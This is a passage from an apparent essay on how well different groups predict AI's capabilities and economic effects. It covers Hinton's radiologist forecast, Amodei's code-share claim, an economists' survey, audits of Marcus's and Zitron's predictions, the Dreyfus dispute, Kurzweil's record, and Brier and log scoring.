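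Other evidence fits the trough badly, but it concerns how much people think AI helps, and MacKenzie's graph is about how sure they are. In the 2025 trial, machine-learning experts expected a bigger speed-up than the programmers who would use the tools did, and Anthropic's staff have made some of the largest claims about their own productivity, but someone who expects a large gain can still be very unsure of it. To test the trough properly, somebody would have to ask model builders, product builders and critics the same question about the same model, and how confident they were in their answers.

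Anthropic's staff are also hard to place on the graph, since they make Claude and use it all day. Lahsen, who observed and interviewed climate modellers, had the same difficulty because several groups had contributed to each model and many of the contributors were also users. A programmer at Anthropic who says that Claude has made her twelve times as productive is speaking as a user.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its survey. They don't train the models, but METR had run the trial, and it tentatively suggests that knowing about the trial made them more careful. They may equally have overcorrected, or do work that AI helps with less. If METR's explanation is right, people become more cautious about AI's benefits when they see how hard those benefits are to measure, and neither training a model nor building on one necessarily shows them that.

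Lahsen also found that climate modellers were sometimes less able than some users to spot their models' shortcomings. The same could easily happen in AI. An airline's developers who read a thousand complaints a day may find a fault that the laboratory's tests missed, even if they don't know what caused it or whether the next model will have it.

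## Predicting the effects of AI on work and the economy

Most people care more about how AI will affect their jobs than about what a model can do. Predicting that effect takes knowledge that nobody gains by training models, because a lot has to happen between a high test score and a change in employment. The table shows the airline's assistant at each of five stages.

| Stage | What has to happen | Who knows most about it |
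|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model settles nine in ten complaints in a test | Model builders and independent evaluators |
| Reliability | It does as well with real passengers, and its mistakes are cheap | Product builders and experienced complaints staff |
| Product | It works with the booking system, satisfies the law and costs less than staff | Product builders and lawyers |
| Adoption | Most airlines buy it and passengers put up with it | Airline managers, regulators and people who survey firms |
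| Economic result | Call centres employ a third fewer people | Labour economists and call-centre managers |

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model has a 90% chance of passing the test by 2028. If it passes, it has an 80% chance of being reliable enough. After that, there is an 80% chance of a workable product, a 70% chance that most airlines buy it and a 50% chance that call centres then shrink by a third. Multiplying the five numbers gives a 20% chance that the jobs disappear this way. If a model builder somehow knew that the model would pass, the 90% would become 100%, but the final figure would rise only to 22%.

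Her knowledge would matter more if the first number were low, as it is for tasks that no model can do yet. The stages also overlap, because a much better model would be more reliable and easier to sell.

### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down. Inside Story quotes him at greater length as saying it was completely obvious that deep learning, the kind of AI he had helped to develop, would do better than radiologists within five years, though it might take ten.

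Ten years later, the profession is larger. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a site that scores well-known predictions, cites figures showing that the number of American radiologists grew 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. It also cites a projection that supply will grow another 25.7% by 2055 and that the shortage of radiologists will continue. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025.

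The head count ends in 2023, so it provides little evidence about the newest AI systems. But in August 2026 José Luis del Cura, a former president of Spain's society of medical radiology, described the same pattern in Xataka's *La IA no ha acabado con los radiólogos*. He said the number of radiologists had risen and demand for them had risen more.

Hinton has explained his mistake at least twice. He told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That is a weak defence, because a student choosing a career needs to know the timing.

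He gave a more informative second explanation in *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), a June interview with Big Technology. He offered two reasons, which Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes at length. One was that demand for health care is elastic, meaning that people use more of it when it gets cheaper. Suppose ten radiologists at a hospital each read 100 scans a week, and AI lets each of them read 150. The hospital would need only seven radiologists for the same 1,000 scans, but if cheaper and faster scanning raised demand to 1,800 scans, it would need twelve.

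The other reason was that he had not known what radiologists do. He had based his idea of the job on a former student who didn't particularly like people and spent his working life interpreting scans. In a New York Times passage reproduced by New Savanna (2025), the labour economist David Autor had already said that predictions of job losses often "underestimate the complexity of the work that people actually do".

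The economist Joshua Gans, who was present when Hinton spoke in 2016, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. Hinton had the expertise to judge whether AI could do the diagnostic task, but the need for new radiologists depended on many things outside that expertise. This distinction is useful, but even the prediction about capability was too early. Álvaro Palazón, a Spanish radiologist with training in AI, told Xataka that in emergency departments AI reads chest and bone images about as well as an ordinary radiologist, but worse than a specialist in the area. It also tends to mistake nipples for possible tumours on chest X-rays, which can lead to further tests. His colleague Ángel Morales added that European law forbids AI to make clinical decisions without a radiologist's supervision. Hinton's forecast therefore had problems at nearly every stage in the table.

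Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since made a similar mistake about what radiologists do now. According to Radiology Business' *Radiologists criticize Anthropic CEO’s recent comments about the specialty*, he said that the most technical part of the job had gone and that radiologists now walk patients through their scans. Ben White, a neuroradiologist in Dallas, replied that Amodei had "set a new record on how quickly you can be wrong" about the specialty. Amodei overstated how much of the job is talking to patients, which Hinton had pictured radiologists never doing, and either could have checked by asking a few radiologists.

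Such mistakes can do harm when people act on them. A doctor writing in The New Republic, who was in college when Hinton gave his advice, knows at least a few people who chose other careers because of predictions like his. Those choices may have made the shortage worse.

### Amodei and the share of code

Amodei knew far more about programming. In March 2025 he told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months (by September 2025) and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months (by March 2026). He added that programmers would still have to specify what a program should do and make the main design decisions.

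Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. By September 2026 the company was claiming more than 90%. If these figures measure the same thing, Anthropic reached Amodei's first threshold about a year late. Anthropic is also a very favourable case for the forecast, since its engineers have early access to Claude and strong reasons to use it. AI Forecast Ledger grades the forecast as missed.

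Amodei was still much closer than anyone who assumed in March 2025 that Claude's share of Anthropic's code would stay in single digits. His forecast was too early, and it was too general because he said "the code" without saying whose. That is an easy mistake for someone who runs a company where new tools spread in weeks. A column in Business Standard, *AI is transforming tech, but its wider revolution is still delayed*, finds it unsurprising that a technology developed by coders has transformed coders' work first.

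The share of code written by AI is also a poor predictor of employment. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day and an AI system adds 900 more, AI writes 90% of the code even though the programmer writes as much as before. Predicting employment requires knowing how much of the new code replaces human work, how much of it people must check, and how much more software customers want.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured part of this gap in a study that MIT Sloan described in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). They found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads.

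The study counts finished products, whereas METR's developer trial timed individual tasks. The drop from one stage to the next could be because testing and review take as long as before, or because developers are putting more into each release. Download counts also may not reflect improvements for existing users. But if people don't want much more software, better coding models will not change that, and model builders have no special way of knowing whether people want more.

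### Forecasts from economists, AI staff and others

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked five groups the same economic questions between October 2025 and February 2026. Their final sample contained 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours, and the experts received $100 an hour.

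Participants first gave their overall forecasts for the American economy. They then forecast again, assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It finishes years of research in months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and customer-service agents, and powers robots that can help in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, so participants had to judge for themselves how widely it would be used.

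The table gives each group's median forecast for annual economic growth. Like most of the study's results, it combines the AI employees with the policy researchers.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid AI progress | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI employees and policy researchers | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
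| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The growth forecasts for this decade are nearly identical, at about 2.5%. That is above the 2.0% typical of official and private forecasts, but close to the economy's 2.4% growth over the previous five years. Yet the economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61% chance on average. Their main explanation for not forecasting faster growth was that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Some also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

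The AI group and the economists differed mostly about the distant future under rapid progress. In that scenario, the AI group expected the economy to grow 5.3% a year, which would double it in about 13 years. The economists expected 3.5%, which would take 20 years. Despite expecting faster growth, the AI group forecast a lower typical household income by 2050 ($95,000, compared with $100,000) and higher unemployment (8%, compared with 6%).

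This gap comes from different views of how the economy would respond to AI, not from greater confidence in AI's progress. The middle half of the AI group gave the rapid scenario a probability between 5% and 20%, almost the same range as the economists. The AI employees' hands-on experience is least relevant to how the economy would respond, but the economists may still be wrong, since none of them has studied an economy with AI that advanced. Policy researchers also made up almost half the AI group, so its figures don't measure the views of AI employees alone.

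No group's median forecast came close to the most dramatic public claims. Karger and colleagues cite Amodei's suggestion in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. The median economist expected 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% with rapid AI progress. The survey may have missed people with more extreme views, because only about 3% of invited experts completed it. It also displayed past economic data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards the historical average. But *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports a similar result from a Forecasting Research Institute survey, in which about 80% of each group expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like 2026.

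### Whether the dispute is about AI or the economy

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and broadly agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues tested this with the economists' forecasts. They built a probability distribution from each person's low, middle and high estimates of growth, once for rapid progress and once for slow and moderate progress combined. They then divided the total variance, a measure of how widely the forecasts were spread, into four parts.

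Most of the variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 came from each economist's own uncertainty, with 78.7% from uncertainty about growth within each scenario and 4.9% from uncertainty about which scenario would occur. Disagreement between economists accounted for the rest, and it was mostly about the effects of capable AI. Disagreement about growth in a given scenario contributed 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was contributed 0.3%.

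Disagreement about the pace of AI looks unimportant in this survey, at 0.3%, partly because the economists expected even rapid progress to change growth so little. Suppose one economist gives rapid progress a 10% chance and another gives it 50%. Their overall growth forecasts differ by 0.4 percentage points if both think rapid progress would add one point to growth, and by four points if both think it would add ten. Disagreement about the pace of AI would therefore matter a great deal among people who expect an economic explosion.

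Karger and colleagues also accept that participants may have imagined the same scenario differently, in which case some of their apparent disagreement about economics would really be about AI. The written answers suggested that this was a small problem. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a separate panel surveyed in February 2026, gave rapid progress a higher probability but made much the same economic forecasts.

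### Hanania and the missing transformation

In November 2026 the commentator Richard Hanania distinguished the AI industry's prediction that AI would get much better very quickly from its prediction that AI would transform the world. He thought the first was clearly correct, which made the failure of the second more puzzling to him. He asked, "Where is the growth? The job loss?" He concluded that the industry's good record on capability was no reason to trust it about everything else.

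A critic called Mouthy Infidel objected that several measures of capability, including METR's, were growing exponentially and implied very short timelines. Hanania replied in a follow-up that graphs of such measures can mislead. He could also have replied that he had already granted rapid progress in capability, so further progress would weaken his argument only if capability, past some level, starts turning quickly into economic effects.

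Job losses may have begun among young workers, but the evidence that AI caused them is disputed. Karger and colleagues describe a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other workers. In an August 2026 update, the Stanford researchers put the gap at 19%. But a Danish study found a similar decline that was not strongly linked to whether firms had adopted AI, so something else may be responsible.

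The usual reply to Hanania is that the effects will come later. In *The business of AI*, a July 2026 podcast from Faster, Please!, the technology analyst Azeem Azhar compared today's AI assistants to the first light bulbs in workshops. A moving assembly line took far more work and expertise, because factories had to reorganise around it. Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, expects productivity figures to stay flat until companies stop using AI to cut costs and start building with it. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Business Is Still Trying to Figure Out AI*, thinks firms are still learning how to make AI productive.

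Figures on use support them. The Business Standard column cites a PwC survey in which only 14% of workers used generative AI daily and 6% used AI agents. A technology that few people use daily can't have transformed most people's work, however capable it is.

This reply explains the missing growth, but it doesn't justify predictions that came with dates. The economists in the survey had allowed for a delay, but Hinton had not. Anyone who expects mass unemployment within five years is assuming that the delay will be short this time. If people who believe in the lag don't give a date, they can excuse any failed prediction by saying the effects will come later. They could instead say what should change first, such as the share of workers using AI agents daily by the end of 2027, and accept that they were wrong if it doesn't.

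Predictions about AI's social effects have also failed in both directions. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* points out that AI companions surprised most observers, while the widely predicted election manipulation has not materialised. It argues that technical capabilities are easier to predict than social effects, a claim that fits Hanania's account and the two cases above.

AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disagrees most strongly. It predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years and become so capable that current arguments about its limits no longer apply. In that case, the history of electricity would be a poor guide, because electricity could not redesign the factories that used it. The economists had considered AI that finishes years of research in days, and still forecast growth of only 3.5%. They may have underestimated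 such a system, or AI Futures Project may be expecting hospitals, courts and airlines to change too quickly.

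## The records of commentators

Commentators have made public predictions about AI for decades, but it is often hard to decide which of their statements are predictions and which of those came true.

### Why predictions are hard to score

Someone who predicts that the AI bubble will burst, without giving a date, can repeat the prediction through years of rising prices and claim success when prices fall. Someone who makes a vague prediction can likewise decide afterwards what it meant. Some forecasters make predictions that are easier to check. *2025 in AI predictions* records that in 2023 Jessica Taylor published an exact prompt asking for 20 words with certain repetitions, and predicted that in 2025 models would probably still fail at something similar that people find easy. She later marked this prediction as false and wrote that she had underestimated the progress of language models.

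Even a specific prediction is hard to score when it comes partly true. The State of AI Report, an annual survey, grades its own forecasts, and it scored its ten for 2025 as two hits, five partial hits and three misses. Its success rate is 20% if partial hits count as failures, 45% if they count as half, and 70% if they count as successes. The report explains each grade, so readers can decide for themselves. The choice of grades can also make a forecaster look more accurate. Miessler first used ten grades in *Everything Daniel Has Said About AI Since 2016, Graded by His AI*, until readers pointed out that seven of them were for predictions that were right in some way.

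The verdict on a commentator also depends on which claims the grader chooses. An admirer and a critic could each pick ten predictions from the same newsletter and reach opposite verdicts. Grading every claim avoids this problem but includes many that were never in doubt.

Commentators can build impressive records by making easy predictions, but readers learn very little from such records. Suppose two commentators predict every month for four years whether any large airline will close its call centres and give the work to AI, and this happens in 2 of the 48 months. The first always says it won't happen and is right 46 times, or 96%. The second predicts a closure for six of the months, including the two when it happens, so she is right 44 times, or 92%. Yet only her predictions could have helped anyone prepare. A closure happened in one in three of the months she gave a warning for, compared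 with one in 24 months overall.

The essayist deBoer, in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, calls the idea that tomorrow will be much like today "easily the best bet that any human being can ever make". He is probably right, so people who win the bet deserve little credit.

The blogger Scott Alexander had argued that larger models would fix many of the mistakes critics were pointing out. In reply, Gary Marcus offered in 2022 to bet that within a day of getting access to GPT-4, he and a colleague would find lots of failures in its reasoning about time, causes and physical objects. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, Alexander refused because he expected Marcus to win. The bet was about whether the next model would still make some errors, so it could not settle their disagreement about whether that model would fix particular ones.

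### Simon, Minsky and Dreyfus

The best-known early dispute of this kind was between model builders and a philosopher. In 1957 Herbert Simon, who had helped write some of the first AI programs, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In his 1965 book *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*, he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work a man can do". In November 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in three to eight years. Minsky later said that Life had misquoted him, so the quotation is weaker evidence than what Simon wrote in his own book.

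Few people understood the programs of the time better than Simon and Minsky, but both forecasts failed badly. No machine had anything like general intelligence in 1978, when Minsky's eight years ran out, or in 1985, when Simon's twenty years ended.

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who thought intelligence required a body, was teaching at MIT when he attacked AI research in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation. The programs he examined could prove theorems in logic and solve other well-defined problems, and their makers expected to reach ordinary intelligence by extending the same methods. Dreyfus compared these makers to a man who climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

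The programs followed explicit rules for handling symbols, and Dreyfus argued that human skill mostly doesn't work that way. A good chess player notices which part of the board matters and then calculates a little, rather than counting out thousands of moves. Someone who hears an ambiguous sentence usually understands it from the situation without listing the possible meanings. Dreyfus doubted that programmers could turn these abilities into rules.

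AI researchers were furious with Dreyfus. Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who also disagreed with him, later recalled being the only person in the field willing to be seen having lunch with him. In a 1968 reply subtitled *A Budget of Fallacies*, Minsky's colleague Seymour Papert argued that Dreyfus had misunderstood the programs he criticised. Papert also made fun of his suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. An engineer at Bell Labs built a robot that played ping-pong in the 1980s.

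Dreyfus had also written that no chess program could play even amateur chess. In 1967 Papert organised a game between Dreyfus and Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost. A newsletter for AI researchers ran a headline celebrating his defeat. Dreyfus protested, fairly, that he had only been describing the programs of 1965, but his description was out of date within two years.

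Dreyfus was right about the dates. He was also largely right about the method, because researchers never wrote down enough rules to cover what everybody knows about daily life. Partly for that reason, governments in Britain and the United States cut funding for AI in the 1970s. Today's models learn from examples. Dreyfus later thought neural networks more promising than rules, but he doubted they would learn to generalise as people do.

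Dreyfus was wrong to think that because people do something one way, a machine could not do it another way. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, mainly by searching through possible moves at enormous speed. The win came thirty years after Simon's deadline, but it used the approach that Dreyfus had thought inadequate. Today's language models can also hold long conversations without a body or a childhood, which is hard to reconcile with his wider claims.

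Dreyfus, an outsider, was more accurate about timing than two leading model builders, but he then lost to a chess program. He deserves more credit than someone who simply assumed that little would change within Simon's twenty years, because he explained which problems would hold the field up. He was wrong to treat those problems as permanent. Simon was wildly wrong about his own field despite his contributory expertise, though one dispute can't show that philosophers usually forecast better than engineers.

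### Marcus's 2,218 claims

Marcus is in some ways Dreyfus's successor, and the largest of the recent audits covers his Substack newsletter. In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, Dave Goldblatt extracted 2,218 claims from the 474 posts that Marcus had published since May 2022. He had Anthropic's Claude grade each claim against the model's assessment of the facts on 2 March 2026. As a check, ChatGPT grouped the claims into 164 themes and compared the themes with the AI companies' documents.

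Goldblatt concluded that Marcus was right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked, and did best when he criticised something specific and technical, such as a security weakness. Marcus did worse on the bigger questions. In a Hacker News discussion copied by the site frontpage, Goldblatt said that the grader rated 57% of 120 claims about hallucination, the tendency of models to state false things confidently, as supported, and 41% of 63 claims about a financial bubble as contradicted. The evidence was strongest against Marcus's claims that deep learning was "hitting a wall", and Goldblatt said Marcus had made more of these claims even as the evidence against them grew.

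Critics in the same discussion pointed out that no person had checked the verdicts and that Claude had not recorded its reasons or sources. One reader listed claims that Claude had marked as supported, including "A cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand." Another asked why OpenAI would ever confirm an accusation against itself on its blog. Goldblatt accepted much of this criticism and agreed that the dataset was closer to a first draft than a final verdict.

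The graders, Claude and ChatGPT, also came from companies that Marcus criticizes. Nobody has shown that this lowered his score, and it may have made little difference. But if his best-known complaint, that language models are unreliable, is right, it also applies to the grades they gave his claims. The broad contrast between his technical claims and his bubble claims is more believable than any single percentage, because the two models agreed on both groups.

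A bigger problem is that many of the claims describe the present. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* recounts that in January 2020 Marcus published simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and called them a clear sign that it was time to consider other approaches. Two years later GPT-3 could answer most of them. He then listed 15 problems that GPT-3 failed, and a year later GPT-4 could solve most of those. Each list was accurate when he published it, so a grader who scores claims one at a time would mark both as correct. His implied forecast, that larger models of the same kind would not fix such errors, did much worse.

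In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a reply to an essay by Alexander, Marcus accepted that the models kept getting better but pointed out that Alexander had not claimed to prove him wrong.

Marcus has also made forecasts with deadlines, which are a fairer test. In March 2024 he predicted that by the end of the year there would be seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars, no robust solution to hallucination and no massive advance. His count of models was too low, but he was right about prices and hallucination. Whether he was right about a massive advance depends on whether o3 counts, since OpenAI announced it in late December but did not release it until 2025.

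### Zitron's predictions

Ed Zitron runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter attacking the AI industry. For *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Luu asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones. He read or skimmed the original posts and removed any predictions that were untestable or bound to be true. Tsai (2026) reproduces some of the results in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*. The table gives four of the predictions.

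| Zitron's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| Meta was "kind of a dying company" (November 2024) | Its revenue grew 22% in 2025, to $201 billion |
| Google's target of 500 million Gemini users was absurd | Gemini reached 750 million by the end of the year |
| Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion | It sold for $60 billion |
| The AI bubble would burst by the end of June 2026 | AI shares fell sharply in November |

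Luu objected to Zitron's confidence as much as to his errors. Zitron had written that somebody at Google should lose their job over the Gemini target. That implies near certainty, and a forecaster who is nearly certain should almost never be wrong. Zitron also denied progress that had already happened, saying in January 2026 that models were basically the same as a year earlier. An anonymous commenter, simianwords, quotes him as writing in 2024 that he saw no signs that transformers could do significantly more than they already did.

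Luu says he has no particular stake in AI beyond index funds and a few small investments, and that he once failed a phone interview at an AI lab. He had argued since 2015 that people underestimate AI's ability to replace workers. He began the audit after seeing a hostile Reddit post about Zitron, and his contempt for Zitron's reasoning is obvious throughout. He admits that reading so much of it probably made him careless, and he corrected one entry after a reader pointed out that he had confused GPT-4.5 with GPT-5.

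Luu also left out a prediction that Zitron got right, that OpenAI would either collapse or raise much more money. He reasoned that one or the other was almost bound to happen because OpenAI already expected to lose money. Leaving out such predictions is sensible, but it makes Zitron's record look worse. Anyone can still look up Meta's revenue and the price of Cursor, which don't depend on any of this.

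Zitron's defenders told Luu that he had ignored other arguments, that Zitron had never said such things, or that Zitron was early rather than wrong. Zitron has written that his thoroughness frustrates less thorough people. Luu responds by citing the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found that Zitron's estimate of Anthropic's revenue left out ten days in February and counted ten days in March twice.

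### The bubble in November 2026

Both audits were done before the market fall that Marcus and Zitron had most wanted to predict. NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week* (2026) reports that the Nasdaq, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 10% in the week of Anthropic's stock market debut, its worst week since March 2020. Jared's *AI Bubble Update* put the index 18% below its recent peak and noted that semiconductor shares had fallen 43% after doubling. Share prices then jumped when Nvidia reinstated its chief executive.

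On 5 November, before the worst week, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Marcus on AI* that the bubble "may finally have popped". According to Asianet Newsable's *Ed Zitron Calls Anthropic IPO ‘Exit Liquidity’*, Zitron told the television channel CNBC that prices would keep falling, though he did not know how far.

If this was the bubble bursting, it came about five months after Zitron's deadline. Amodei's forecast about code came true at Anthropic about a year late. A grader who gives Amodei credit for that forecast should be just as lenient with Zitron, and a strict grader should fail both.

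Zitron had warned about AI companies' dependence on borrowing and on money that Nvidia lends to its own customers, and investors were worried about both. NHPR also lists a rise in interest rates, the midterm elections and the upheaval at Nvidia among the reasons for the fall, none of which followed from his claim that the technology had stopped improving. Luu had argued before the fall that even the collapse of OpenAI and Anthropic would not make existing models less capable. A reader can therefore take a commentator's warnings about AI finance seriously without accepting the same commentator's views on what models can do.

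### Kurzweil and the futurists

Luu had been just as hard on optimists. In a 2022 review, he graded predictions by the people on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, using those old enough to check. Because he used someone else's list, he couldn't pick the people he expected to fail.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and engineer at Google, had the most impressive reputation. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote in an article that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions were correct and another 12 were essentially correct, or 86% in total. Luu checked the list that Diamandis had cited and got 7%. Even if Luu graded harshly, the gap is so large that nobody should quote either figure without looking at some of the predictions.

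Kurzweil's forecasts about lifespan went wrong because he extended a curve without asking what was producing it, although he was an experienced engineer. In 2001 he wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be rising by more than a year annually. People's remaining life expectancy would then stop shrinking as they aged. Luu found that the actual rise was about 0.3 years a year worldwide and 0.2 in the United States, and that much of the worldwide gain came from poorer countries catching up. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date for passing the one-year mark to 2029.

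The other futurists also did badly. Michio Kaku, a physicist, scored 3%. Patrick Dixon scored 10%, the best among those with enough clear predictions to count. Luu found that the weakest forecasters applied one or two big ideas to every subject and rarely examined their past mistakes.

For comparison, Luu added people he remembered as good forecasters. The programmer Steve Yegge scored 50% and was mostly right about the general direction. Bill Gates and other early Microsoft leaders were too vague about dates to be scored, but they judged remarkably well which technologies would matter. Luu attributed their success to deep knowledge of their field and a steady flow of information from inside large companies. The economist Bryan Caplan scored 100%, mostly by betting against other people's rash predictions, much like the commentator who predicts every month that no airline will close its call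 centres.

Yegge's and Gates's records support the idea that working in a field helps people predict it. But Luu chose the two because he already knew they had predicted well, and he didn't look for equally knowledgeable people who had predicted badly, such as Simon.

### Two outsiders who judged well

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, published *The Scaling Hypothesis* in May 2020, days after OpenAI described GPT-3. GPT-3 had about 100 times as many weights as GPT-2 but almost the same design, and it could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Gwern argued that models would keep gaining abilities as they grew, and that most researchers had not taken this possibility seriously. Companies soon spent billions of dollars on training larger models, and the models that followed were far more capable.

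Gwern had no access to OpenAI's private results and relied on its published papers. But he was not only a commentator, since he had fine-tuned GPT-2 to write poetry and trained programs that generated pictures. His essay contains too few dated predictions to calculate a hit rate, and its most ambitious claim, that scale could lead all the way to general intelligence, remains unresolved. Laboratories have also added new methods, such as inference scaling, so size alone does not explain later progress.

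In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast for each year from 2022, on the forum LessWrong. He had a background in philosophy and worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit research group. He joined OpenAI only in 2022, so inside knowledge can't explain the forecast.

He expected enormous excitement about chatbots, arguments over whether they really understood anything, and programs that combined many calls to a model to do longer pieces of work. He predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10^25 calculations. Epoch AI's estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced in December 2023 and released in February 2024, is about the same. He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another, but Meta's Cicero was already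 among the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022.

His biggest errors were about society. He expected AI propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate political territories by 2026, but no split that complete has happened. Readers who later reviewed the post generally judged it a success, particularly on the technology.

Thousands of people write about AI's future, and a few would make accurate predictions by luck alone. Luck is a poor explanation for Kokotajlo's record because he got many separate details right, but it is harder to rule out for Gwern, whose main prediction was a single large one. Both read the technical papers closely and took a published trend more seriously than many professionals did, which suggests that well-informed outsiders can sometimes predict AI capabilities well without working at a laboratory.

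### What audiences reward

Many commentators earn their living from subscriptions, books and speaking fees, so they need attention more than accuracy. Podcasts rarely invite guests who say that the market could go either way. Luu quotes the security researcher Michał Zalewski, who says that the surest way to gain a following is to take positions that are "crisp, strong, and leave no room for doubt". Zalewski adds that provocative writers get more attention, become more provocative, and may end up unable to change an opinion that has become their personal brand.

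Zitron's career fits this description. Tsai quotes a Wired profile saying that Zitron's newsletter has more than 80,000 subscribers and that broadcasters turned to him when they wanted someone to discuss the AI bubble. Tsai also quotes the blogger Nick Heer, who complains that more careful critics of AI spending get less attention. Optimists benefit from the same demand, and Kurzweil's 86% figure spread because people repeated it without checking.

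Commentators may suffer little from a wrong prediction. The biologist Paul Ehrlich warned in the late 1960s that India could not feed its growing population, and Indian food production then rose rapidly. In 2015 he said his language would be "even more apocalyptic today". Zitron responded to his missed dates by writing that attaching predictions to a time wasn't very useful, and Luu found that he made fewer dated claims after that.

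Some careful writers find an audience. Luu suspects that Simon Willison has more readers among programmers than Zitron does, and says that sponsors support Willison's work. Willison's readers use AI systems every day and can quickly notice a false claim about what the systems do. Most television viewers can't, so a television commentator has less to fear from being wrong.

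## Forecasting tests that compare the groups

Forecasting tests compare people more fairly than audits of newsletters do, because everyone answers the same questions before anyone knows the results. An audit can score only the claims the newsletter's author chose to make. Researchers have run several forecasting tests about AI. None of them divides people into model builders, product builders and commentators, but some compare people who work on AI with people who are good at forecasting in general.

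### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that the airline's assistant will pass its test by December. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the square of the gap between her probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (p − o)²

A forecaster who gives the assistant a 70% chance of passing scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it passes and 0.49 if it fails. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question guarantees 0.25, so a forecaster who averages more than that has done worse than if she had answered 50% every time.

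The log score depends only on the probability she gave to whatever actually happened:

Log score = −ln(probability given to what happened)

Her log score is 0.36 if the assistant passes and 1.20 if it fails, and again lower is better. The two rules differ most on confident mistakes. If an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are almost identical (0.98 and 0.998), but their log scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Anyone who had given it a 0% chance would have an infinite log score.

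Under either rule, a forecaster does best on average by stating the probability she believes. If she thinks the chance is 70%, she can expect a Brier score of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%.

*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) lists calibration and resolution as two components of a good Brier score. Resolution means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. If three in ten AI assistants pass an airline's test, a forecaster who gives every assistant a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, so she can't help the airline choose between two assistants.

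### Two early comparisons

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. The experts' predictions looked much like the non-experts', and both looked like earlier predictions that had already failed. Many people in both groups expected human-level AI in 15 to 25 years, regardless of when they made the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala could not score most of the predictions because the dates had not arrived. Their analysis therefore showed that experts and non-experts made similar predictions, but not that the two groups were equally accurate.

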